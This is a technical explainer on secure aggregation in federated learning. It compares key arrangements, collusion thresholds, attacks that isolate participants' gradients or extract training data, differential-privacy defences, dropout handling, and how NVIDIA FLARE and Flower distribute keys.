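The advantage was somewhat smaller with the parameters that Morona-Mínguez and colleagues used in their speed tests. The new protocol needed 42 bits per gradient entry at 21 bits of precision, while threshold encryption needed 240 bits at 20 bits of precision. For a model with 16.4 million parameters, each encrypted gradient would take about 86 MB instead of 492 MB. The estimate of 8 leaves out a rounding term that matters for BFV at this precision. Each participant also sends a partial decryption, which takes another 42 bits per entry in the new protocol.

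The speed tests used 32 participants, randomly generated gradients and a single processor thread:

| Step | New protocol, BFV | New protocol, CKKS | Threshold, BFV | Threshold, CKKS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, per participant | 2.56 s | 2.53 s | 6.45 s | 12.61 s |
| Addition by the server | 1.42 s | 1.43 s | 2.44 s | 3.13 s |
| Joint decryption, per participant | 2.13 s | 2.34 s | 28.76 s | 37.29 s |
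| Total | 6.12 s | 6.35 s | 37.65 s | 53.03 s |

The new protocol was about six times as fast as the threshold scheme with BFV and eight times as fast with CKKS, even though its CKKS version delivered 30 bits of precision instead of 20. Most of the difference came from joint decryption, where participants in the threshold scheme must generate and add the large smudging noise. The times cover only computation, so the new protocol's smaller ciphertexts would save further time on a slow connection.

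Very high precision reduces the advantage for CKKS. At 80 bits, the new protocol took 17 seconds, 13 of them for joint decryption, because the numbers no longer fit in the units the processor handles directly. The BFV version still took only 6 seconds at 46 bits.

Setup is the only step that takes longer than in threshold encryption, because every participant must exchange random values with every other. With 32 participants, it took each one 14 milliseconds, compared with about 2 for the threshold scheme. With 512, it took between 0.28 and 0.74 seconds, depending on the parameters. At the smallest parameters, each participant would send the others about 5.5 MB in total. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues conclude that a federation whose membership changes could repeat setup every round without it becoming the slowest step.

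## What can colluders still learn when every participant has its own key?

Even when every participant has its own key, if all but one collude, they can recover the remaining participant's gradient by subtracting their own from the aggregate. A dishonest server can create this situation, for example by enrolling fake participants. Defences make it harder to isolate one participant, or add noise so that the aggregate reveals less about each participant.

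### Why do papers state different limits?

In the running example, A and C can subtract their gradients of 3 and 8 from the total of 16 to get B's gradient, 5. Many papers therefore claim protection against at most N − 2 colluders among N participants. *VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025) describes a system based on functional encryption that needs at least two honest participants. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Homomorphic Adversarial Networks* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) claims privacy even if N − 2 participants collude with the server. Its system encrypts gradients with neural networks, which are hard to prove secure. The privacy claim is instead based on tests in which simulated attackers failed, and a better attacker might succeed.

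The theorem of Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, by contrast, holds for up to N − 1 colluders. The two limits are compatible because the theorem does not protect anything the colluders can compute from the total and their own gradients. If B is the only honest participant, that includes B's gradient. But the theorem still rules out other leaks, such as the exposure of B's secret key, which could reveal gradients from other rounds.

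For federations without a server, the limit of K − 3 colluders is equivalent to N − 2, because it does not count the curious participant whom the colluders help. *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Passive Collusion Resilience* (2025) points out that a group of three therefore tolerates no colluders.

Two honest participants are enough to hide how a total divides between them, but the total can still reveal information about their contributions. If every gradient entry lies between 0 and 10 and the two participants' entries add up to 20, each must have sent 10. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues call the protection of individual contributions input privacy, and treat output privacy, which concerns what the result reveals, as a separate problem. The security theorems for threshold encryption and pairwise masks cover only input privacy.

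### What can one participant learn from the aggregate?

A single participant can sometimes recover other people's training data from the aggregate without colluding or breaking the protocol. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, demonstrated this for language models. The attacker compares the model before and after a round to obtain the average gradient, then removes its own contribution. For c participants, the average of the others is

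(c · average − own gradient) / (c − 1).

In the running example, C would calculate (16 − 8)/2 = 4. The attacker then looks for sentences whose gradients fit this average. Whenever it confirms a sentence, it subtracts that sentence's contribution, which makes the remaining ones easier to find.

In one test, four other participants each trained a model with 160 million parameters on 32 short sentences from film reviews. The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 sentences exactly, 51 in the first pass and 49 after subtracting what it had already found. Two earlier attacks, DAGER and SOMP, recovered no complete sentence in any of the settings Shrikanth and colleagues tried.

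Separate keys do not affect this attack, because it uses only the models that every participant receives. Additional participants help mainly by adding sentences to the average. With 512 sentences, the attacker recovered 43.2% when more participants supplied them and 40.8% when each participant used a larger batch.

The attack works fully only on models that process the two main parts of each layer in parallel, such as Pythia and GPT-J. It recovers almost nothing when the aggregate contains far more text than the model's internal width can keep separate. Longer texts are also harder to recover. In one test, the attacker recovered every email when each had up to 48 tokens (words or word fragments), but far fewer at 96 tokens, where a third of the sentences it accepted were wrong.

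A participant may also deviate from the protocol to learn more. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) describes a participant that submits malicious updates to make others' data easier to reconstruct. The paper notes that homomorphic encryption and secure aggregation do not directly protect against such an attacker.

### Four ways to isolate a participant

A server has more options than a participant, because it usually decides who takes part and which model they receive. The table shows how it could learn B's gradient of 5 from totals alone:

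| What the server does | What it can calculate | Does it break the protocol? |
|---|---|---|
| Enrols two fake participants that send 0 | 0 + 5 + 0 = 5 | Yes, by registering false identities |
| Selects B together with its colluders A and C | 16 − 3 − 8 = 5 | Yes, if the selection should be random |
| Compares a round with A, B and C to one with only A and C | 16 − 11 = 5, if the gradients stay the same | No |
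| Sends A and C altered models that produce gradients of 0 | 0 + 5 + 0 = 5 | Yes |

The server does not decrypt B's ciphertext in any of these cases, so B's own key does not help.

### Fake participants and biased selection

Fake participants have valid keys, which the server created for them, so the protocol treats them as genuine. In a threshold system, each one also gives the server another key share.

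A server that can choose who takes part does not need fake participants if it has enough real colluders. *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) describes a server that follows the training protocol except when selecting participants. The risk is greatest in large federations, which select only a small fraction of their members for each round. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Lotto*, consider a population of 200,000, of whom 1,000 collude with the server and 200 take part in a round. The colluders are only 0.5% of the population, but there are more than enough of them to fill every place except B's.

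Colluders can also expose a gradient while many honest participants remain. In the pairwise-mask protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, a malicious server can read B's update if it convinces one group that B is present and another that B is absent. Jiang and colleagues calculate that this takes 2t − s colluders, where s is the number of participants and t the threshold for removing masks. With 100 participants and a threshold of 70, 40 colluders are enough. The server splits the other 60 into two groups of 30, and the 40 colluders bring each group to 70. Signed lists of those present do not prevent this, because the colluders can sign both versions.

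Lotto prevents the server from choosing who takes part in each round. Every member of the population uses its secret key and the round number to calculate a number that nobody else can predict. A member takes part only if its number is below a set limit, and it must attach a proof that lets others check the calculation, so a colluder cannot join by inventing a low number.

With the population above, a server that chooses participants freely can always select a group in which more than 5% are dishonest. Lotto reduces the chance of this to about one in eight million. In tests with up to 700 members, it lengthened training rounds by at most 10%.

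However, Lotto only keeps the share of colluders in a round close to their share of the population. If the server fills the population with fake participants, random selection will pick mostly fakes. Participants can insist on a minimum population size, but this helps only if most members are real. Lotto therefore needs an independent authority to register participants. Jiang and colleagues argue that registering millions of false identities would be expensive if the authority checks official documents, and they cite a Hong Kong certificate service that requires personal identification.

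*Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) uses digital signatures to stop an attacker from impersonating an honest participant. Signatures alone don't stop a fake participant that has registered its own key, because it can produce valid signatures.

### Comparing rounds with different participants

Even a server that follows the protocol and has no colluders can learn individual contributions by comparing totals from different rounds. Suppose A and B take part in one round, B and C in the next, and A and C in a third. Their gradients stay the same, and the totals are 8, 13 and 11. No single total reveals anyone's gradient, but adding the first and third totals and subtracting the second gives 8 + 11 − 13 = 6, which is twice A's gradient.

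In *Securing Secure Aggregation*, Güler and colleagues (2021) studied this problem for participants that send their updated models. They proved that random selection almost certainly lets the server separate all N participants' models after N rounds, provided that each round includes a substantial fraction of the participants and leaves out a substantial fraction. The proof assumes that each participant's model stays the same from round to round. This is roughly true once training has nearly finished, but earlier in training the models change, so the server's equations are not exactly consistent.

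Their remedy is to divide participants into small groups whose members always take part together. The server can then work out each group's total but not each member's contribution. Larger groups give more privacy, but they leave fewer possible combinations and fewer participants in an average round, which slows training. In experiments on handwritten digits and small colour images, the resulting models were about as accurate as those trained with random selection.

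*Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) reports that an attacker can infer more accurately whether a participant trained on a particular record by separating only selected features of the gradients than by separating the complete gradients.

Threshold encryption and pairwise masks do not block this route if the server sees the decrypted aggregate in every round. *TAPFed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses several servers that each combine encrypted updates without learning the result. The participants collect the servers' outputs and complete the decryption. The system tolerates a limited number of malicious servers, but a colluding participant could still pass the decrypted aggregate to a server.

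### Altered models

A malicious server can also use the model to make one participant's data stand out in the total. The survey *Dealing Doubt* (2024) concludes that malicious attackers are much better at isolating individual gradients than servers that only analyse what they receive.

Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a server can do this by sending different models to different participants. The attacks work with any number of participants, even if the secure aggregation protocol is perfect, because the server influences the gradients before the protocol adds them up.

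In other attacks, the server sends every participant the same altered model. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) presents one that recovers the training inputs of a classifier exactly, whatever the batch size. The paper argues that, with enough rounds, the server could still recover all the data under secure aggregation, though it might not know which participant each record came from. That uncertainty would do little to protect medical records, whose contents can identify a person.

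Participants can check the model before they train on it. Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues (2025), in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, review three kinds of check:

| Check | What it detects | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Participants compare the models they received | Different models for different participants | Misses an altered model sent to everyone; unsuitable where models should differ |
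| Cryptographic proof that the model follows from the participants' updates | Any change made by the server | Requires much more computation |
| Search for unusual parameters or structures | Known signs of tampering | Cannot inspect parts of the model that a participant does not receive |

The 2023 paper on property inference gives a more favorable assessment of the second check, stating that cryptographic verification can prevent all attacks in which the server manipulates the common model, without making the model less accurate. The claim does not cover malicious updates from a participant, which the server may have added correctly. Kasyap and colleagues include false global models and selectively omitted updates in their threat model, but their protocol needs at least one honest server.

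### Hiding entries with too few contributors

Many altered-model attacks work because only one participant has a non-zero value at a certain position in the gradient, so the total at that position is that participant's value. Suimon and colleagues propose a protocol that defends against these attacks by revealing a total only if at least t honest participants contributed non-zero values to it. The protocol does not require participants to inspect the model.

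Each participant adds extra masks to its non-zero entries. A separate group of users, the decryptors, can remove these masks. The server tells the decryptors which participants contributed to each entry, and they release the masks only for entries with enough contributors. If the server invents contributors, the decryptors calculate masks that nobody used, so the entry stays unreadable.

Colluding participants could falsely report non-zero values to reach the threshold. The decryptors therefore add the largest expected number of colluders to t. For example, if up to 10 participants may collude and each total should include at least 5 honest contributions, the threshold is 15. Colluders then cannot isolate the last honest participant by subtraction, because the server never receives a total with only one honest contribution. This guarantee holds only if no more participants collude than expected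 and fewer than a third of the decryptors collude or drop out.

Suimon and colleagues tested the protocol with 256 participants, 40 decryptors and gradients of five million entries. They protected 10% of the entries, since known attacks mostly target certain layers. Compared with Flamingo, the protocol they built on, this added 1.6 seconds for a user and 6 seconds for the server, and increased users' traffic by 21%. When they protected 40% of the entries, a user's computing time was up to 6.4 times as long as with Flamingo.

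The model cannot learn from entries that remain hidden. In a test with 100 participants training on handwritten digits, hiding entries lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point when everyone had a similar mix of digits. When each participant had only two of the ten digits, their gradients overlapped less, and accuracy fell by up to five points at thresholds of 20 and 30.

The protocol also assumes that most gradient entries are zero or small enough to round to zero. It shows which entries each participant changed, and Suimon and colleagues acknowledge that this can reveal general properties of the training data. The protocol also counts contributors without considering the size of their contributions, so a total can still consist mostly of one participant's value.

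### Adding noise to the aggregate

Differential privacy addresses output privacy directly by adding random noise, so that the result depends only slightly on any one participant. Let D and D′ be two collections of training data that differ only in whether they include B's data, and let M be the noisy aggregation. For every set R of possible results, M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ.

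A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, including B's data makes any result at most about 11% more likely.

Noise also makes the subtraction attack less accurate. If the noise in the running example is −4, the participants see a total of 12 instead of 16. A and C then calculate 12 − 3 − 8 = 1, while B's true gradient is 5. They cannot correct this error unless they know the noise, so neither the server nor any one participant should generate all of it.

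In distributed differential privacy, each participant adds a share of the noise to its gradient before encrypting it. *DisAgg* (2026) describes combining this with secure aggregation as a strong, provable guarantee that nobody can reconstruct an individual's data. The guarantee's strength depends on ε and on how many participants add their noise honestly.

Colluders can leave out their shares of the noise, or add them and subtract them later. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect in a federation of 700 members, with 70 taking part in each of 50 rounds. When 40% of the participants added no noise, ε rose from the planned 6 to 11.8. The factor e^ε, which limits how much one participant can change the probability of a result, rose from about 400 to more than 130,000.

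Honest participants can compensate by adding more noise. If the aggregate needs noise with variance σ² and up to T of N participants may collude, each participant must add noise with variance σ²/(N − T). With ten participants and eight possible colluders, each adds half of the required variance. If everyone is honest, the total variance is five times what was needed, which makes the model less accurate for no benefit. To protect against nine colluders, each participant must add all the required noise itself, which is called local differential privacy.

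*Cutting Through Privacy* describes local differential privacy as the only robust defence its authors know of against their attack, though this defence makes the model less useful. In a test with 128 sentences, Shrikanth and colleagues also found that every noise level they tried reduced the number of sentences recovered exactly from 100 to zero. Limiting the size of the gradients without adding noise had no effect. They counted only exact matches, so fragments may still have leaked. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* warns that differential privacy does not always improve protection against a participant who also submits malicious updates.

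Some training methods need less noise because they coordinate it across rounds, but a malicious server can exploit this coordination. In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) explain that the server could repeat a round with different fake participants, work out the earlier noise and recover past updates. They propose adding the noise inside secure hardware on the server, which proves to participants that it is running the correct program. Randomly chosen participants also check that the server has not reset the hardware to an earlier round. The server cannot ensure that its colluders are chosen, so the chance that a false record goes undetected can be as low as one in 100 million. Participants still have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer.

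## Which key arrangement suits which federation?

A federation of a few institutions can use almost any key arrangement. The choice depends mainly on whether the institutions can be sure that none of them will ever collude with the server. For them, separate keys now add so little overhead that a shared key mainly saves setup and software work. A federation of thousands of phones has far fewer options, because some phones drop out in every round and nobody knows all their owners. Pairwise masks with a recovery step suit phones best.

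### Five questions to settle first

1. Could the server collude with any participant? If nobody can rule this out, a shared key is unsuitable.
2. Are the channels private? A shared key requires private channels in every round. With threshold encryption, the ciphertexts can travel over public channels if recipients can verify who sent them.
3. May the server see the aggregate? With pairwise masks it always does, whereas encryption lets participants keep the aggregate to themselves.
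4. Do participants drop out or join midway? Arrangements that need everyone's help to decrypt stop working when one participant is missing.
5. Who would create the keys? Whoever generates a shared key can decrypt everything encrypted with it. In most of the other designs, participants generate their own secrets.

### When is a shared key good enough?

A shared key suits a small group of institutions that know one another, have signed an agreement and distrust only the server. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues consider it the simplest and most efficient option if the channels are private and nobody colludes. Any participant can decrypt the aggregate alone, so decryption still works when others are absent.

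The extra training time can be modest. In NVIDIA's *Federated Learning with Homomorphic Encryption*, two to eight simulated participants trained a model to outline the spleen in CT scans. Encrypting the whole model lengthened training by 16% to 20% and enlarged each message from 19 MB to 283 MB. Encrypting only three important layers reduced the message to 43 MB and the delay to at most 5%, but left the other layers readable.

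Most of this overhead comes from homomorphic encryption itself, so it arises with either shared or separate keys. A shared key removes the need for joint setup and joint decryption.

A shared key is less suitable when membership changes. A hospital that leaves keeps its copy of the key, and one that joins receives a key that also decrypts the ciphertexts the server has stored from earlier rounds. The federation should therefore replace the key whenever membership changes, which makes sharing one key less convenient.

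### What happens when a participant vanishes?

If decryption needs every participant, one absence stalls the round. If each participant is independently unavailable 1% of the time, all of them are present in about 90% of rounds with ten participants, but in only 37% with a hundred. Phones are much less reliable. TU Berlin's *Handling User Dropouts* gives typical dropout rates of 5% to 30% per round. Even at 5%, a hundred phones would all stay connected in less than 1% of rounds.

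Threshold encryption with t-of-n sharing keeps working as long as t participants remain. In Hosseini and colleagues' system, everyone must respond during setup, but any t participants can decrypt afterwards. Its stated guarantee allows for t − 1 colluding parties including the server, so it covers the server colluding with up to t − 2 participants.

They compared it with a simpler remedy, creating new keys every round for whoever is available. This took more time in their experiments, and it still fails if someone drops out between setup and encryption. The protocol of Morona-Mínguez and colleagues has a much lighter setup, so repeating it every round is more practical, but a participant who drops out after setup still prevents the others from recovering the total.

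xMK-CKKS also fails when participants drop out, as Hosseini and colleagues report. Pairwise masks survive thanks to their recovery step, provided that at least t participants remain.

### Late arrivals and lost keys

A lost key rarely destroys earlier work, because participants already have the current model in readable form. At worst, they lose one round and create new keys. The arrangements differ in how many participants have to take part in the replacement:

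| Arrangement | A newcomer joins | A participant loses its key |
|---|---|---|
| Shared key | Receives a copy of the key | Gets another copy |
| Threshold, all shares needed | Everyone repeats setup to give it a share | Everyone repeats setup |
| Threshold, t shares needed | Everyone repeats setup to give it a share | The others continue while t shares remain |
| xMK-CKKS | Everyone encrypts under a new combined key | Everyone encrypts under a new combined key |
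| SMHE | Publishes its own public key | Publishes a new public key |
| Pairwise masks | Agrees on masks in the next round | Counts as absent, then agrees on new masks |
| Secret keys with shares that add up to zero | Everyone creates new shares | Everyone creates new shares |

A newcomer to a threshold system can also contribute without a share, because anyone can encrypt with the collective public key. Hosseini and colleagues extend their system to participants who missed the setup. But the newcomer has no share to withhold, so it depends on the existing shareholders.

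A stolen key is more serious than a lost one. In a t-of-n system, a thief with one share is in the same position as a colluder, so the federation can tolerate one fewer colluding participant. If the participants create a new key, the stolen share becomes useless for later rounds.

### A combined key for whoever is online

*An Efficient and Multi-Private Key Secure Aggregation Scheme for Federated Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for federations whose membership varies from round to round. Participants choose their own keys without a trusted issuer, and the server combines the public keys of those who are online. Only the server can decrypt the aggregate, unlike in most of the encrypted systems described so far. This suits a company that pays others for their data and wants to keep the final model to itself.

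Each participant hides its gradient with a random number r and the server's public key, then encrypts the information needed to remove r under the combined key. The server can decrypt that information only for the total of the gradients, and only with help from every participant online.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with ordinary numbers. Let the server's secret key be 6 and the participants' keys 2, 4 and 1, so that the combined key is 7. Each participant also chooses a second random number, v:

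| Participant | Gradient m | r | v | Locked gradient, m + 6r | Locked r, r + 7v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 21 | 17 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 36 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Total | 16 | 6 | 10 | 52 | 76 |

The server sends everyone the total of v, which is 10. The participants multiply it by their keys and return 20, 40 and 10, which total 70. The server computes 76 − 70 = 6, the total of r, and then 52 − 6·6 = 16, the sum of the gradients. In the real scheme, these keys and random numbers appear only as exponents of a public number, so the server cannot read them directly.

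Participants pack many gradient entries into one number to save space. With the multipliers 1 and 100, the pairs of entries (3, 4), (5, 1) and (8, 2) become 403, 105 and 208. These add up to 716, from which the server reads the totals 16 and 7. The multipliers must be far enough apart that no total runs into the digits of the next.

Yang and colleagues state that the scheme tolerates N − 2 absent participants and a server that colludes with N − 2 participants. Both limits need qualification:

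- The absentees must be missing before the round starts. If C disappears after sending its gradient, the server receives only 60 of the 70 it needs. It cannot leave out C's messages either, because A and B encrypted under a combined key that includes C's. The round has to start again.
- At least two of the participants online must be honest. If eight of ten are absent, neither of the other two may collude with the server.

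The system also relies on the server to follow the protocol. The server announces who is online and supplies the combined key. Participants check only that this key differs from their own, because a match would mean that nobody else was taking part.

The security argument for Yang and colleagues' scheme is weaker than the one for the protocol of Morona-Mínguez and colleagues. Yang and colleagues show that one way for colluders to pool their secrets reveals only the sum of the two honest participants' gradients, but other ways might reveal more. Their proof against a server acting alone relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption for a group of numbers modulo a prime p, but the scheme calculates modulo p², and they do not show that the assumption holds there. A federation should not rely on the scheme until someone has resolved this point.

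In tests with ten participants and 10,000 to 40,000 gradient entries, the scheme took about half as long as PCFL, an earlier system that combines secret sharing with homomorphic encryption. It sent almost as little data as unencrypted training. However, the tests used a prime of only 512 bits, and researchers have already computed discrete logarithms modulo primes of that size. A prime of 2,048 bits or more, now customary, would make each operation slower.

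### Who holds the key in current software?

NVIDIA FLARE, an open-source framework popular in medical research, has built-in homomorphic encryption that uses a shared key for federated averaging. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the participants' files contain both the public and the secret key, while the server's file contains neither. NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.lighter.impl.he* shows that the software writes the same secret key into every participant's file. The component is still part of FLARE and uses the CKKS scheme by default, according to NVIDIA's *nvflare.lighter.impl.he module*.

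FLARE gives each participant its own certificate and private key, but these only identify the participant and protect its connection to the server. They do not stop one participant from decrypting another's gradient.

A project administrator creates these files with a provisioning tool and sends them to the participants, for instance by email. In NVIDIA's description, the administrator also receives the server's files. An administrator who runs the server and keeps copies of the participants' files has the secret key without any participant's help. A federation that uses this feature should have someone independent of the server generate the files. Developers can also replace the component with their own, or run the server in secure hardware, which FLARE supports.

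NVIDIA describes the protection similarly for XGBoost, which trains decision trees. When participants hold different records with the same features, they encrypt histograms that summarize their gradients. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning for XGBoost* explains that this protects the histograms from the server, but participants can still learn about the overall data from the combined histogram.

Flower offers per-participant secrets through two systems based on pairwise masks, SecAgg and SecAgg+, both listed in its *Secure Aggregation Protocols*. *Source code for flwr.server.workflow.secure_aggregation.secagg_workflow* describes how participants create their own keys and exchange encrypted shares of them. The user sets how many shares the server needs to remove a missing participant's masks, and so balances tolerance of dropouts against resistance to collusion.

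Flower users can also publish their own apps, which may distribute keys differently. In mohammad's demonstration, *Federated Learning with Homomorphic Encryption and Flower*, participants encrypt their updates and the server decrypts the aggregate. The server must therefore hold the secret key, which would also let it decrypt each update. The app uses synthetic updates, but a developer who copied its design would leave participants with no protection from a curious server.

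Product descriptions often emphasise that the server has no key, as IBM says of the aggregator in its federated learning service. Buyers also need to ask whether all participants hold the same key.

Developers who want threshold encryption can use the Lattigo library, but they have to connect it to a training framework themselves. Standards may eventually make this easier. Wu and colleagues report that the US standards agency NIST has highlighted threshold and multi-key encryption as promising candidates for standardisation.

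### Five hospitals

Suppose five hospitals train a model on a server run by a cloud company. They have signed a contract, their computers are nearly always online, and they do not want the company to see the model.

If each participant has a 1% chance of leaking its secret, as in the earlier illustration, a shared key has about a 5% chance of leaking during the project. The hospitals might accept this for a short pilot with less sensitive data. For a longer project, they can avoid the risk by using per-participant keys, which add little overhead.

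The protocol of Morona-Mínguez and colleagues fits the five hospitals well. Its ciphertexts are less than a fifth the size of those in threshold encryption, and the cloud company could not read the model. All five hospitals have to take part, but if each is unavailable 1% of the time, they are all present in 95% of rounds. When one is absent, the others can wait for it or repeat the short setup without it.

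If five hospitals cannot accept delays, they could use threshold encryption in which any four of them can decrypt, so a round can finish with one hospital absent. When all five take part, this tolerates three colluders, the most that any arrangement can with five hospitals. When one is absent, the total contains only four gradients, and the scheme tolerates at most two colluders among those four hospitals.

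Neither design is a built-in option in FLARE or Flower. Hospitals that cannot develop their own software could use Flower's pairwise masks if they are willing to let the cloud company see the aggregate.

### Ten thousand phones

Suppose an app developer recruits 10,000 phones and selects 500 for each round. A shared key would be too risky, because even if each phone had only a one in 10,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. Requiring all 500 phones to help decrypt would fail in practically every round. Threshold encryption with key shares for all 10,000 phones would tolerate absences in later rounds, but every phone would have to respond during setup.

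Pairwise masks avoid these problems, because the 500 phones agree on masks for one round and need no common key. The developer must still choose a threshold. Yang and colleagues cite a recommendation of just over two thirds for such systems, which here means 334 phones. With 5% dropouts, about 475 phones remain, more than enough for recovery. With 30%, an average of 350 remain, and if the dropouts are independent, about 5% of rounds will fail because fewer than 334 phones remain.

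A threshold of 300 would almost eliminate these failures and still withstand 299 colluders if the server follows the protocol. But it would protect less against a server that lies about which phones are absent, so the developer would do better to repeat the occasional failed round.

Phones can handle the extra data, since Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol less than doubles the traffic even with 1,024 participants. SecAgg+ reduces the work further.

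Against fake phones and leaks from the aggregate, the federation also needs independent registration, random selection and added noise.

### The arrangements side by side

The table shows how many of N participants can collude with the server before it can read an honest participant's gradient. These counts hold if everyone follows the protocol and all N participants contribute to the total. The overhead figures come from different experiments, so they indicate only the rough size of each overhead.

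| Arrangement | Colluders tolerated | If a participant drops out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key | None | Training continues | One leak exposes everyone; messages grew from 19 to 283 MB in NVIDIA's test |
| Key held by a second server | N − 2, if the servers do not collude | Training continues | An independent operator; 5.6 seconds per training step instead of 2.2 |
| Threshold, all shares needed | N − 2 | The round stalls | 240 bits per gradient entry |
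| Threshold, t shares needed | t − 1, up to N − 2 | Training continues while t remain | Large smudging noise and an additional setup round |
| xMK-CKKS | N − 2, with enough smudging noise | The round stalls | A new combined key whenever membership changes |
| SMHE | No proof for collusion | The server can exclude absentees, but only before it adds the ciphertexts | 1.3 to 1.7 times the training time of CDKS |
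| Pairwise masks | t − 1, up to N − 2 | The others help remove the missing masks | 1.73 times the data with 1,024 participants |
| Secret keys with shares that add up to zero | N − 2 | The round stalls until participants repeat setup | 42 bits per gradient entry, and as much again for decryption |
| Combined key for those online (Yang and colleagues) | N − 2 claimed, with a gap in the proof | The round restarts | An additional exchange with every participant in each round |
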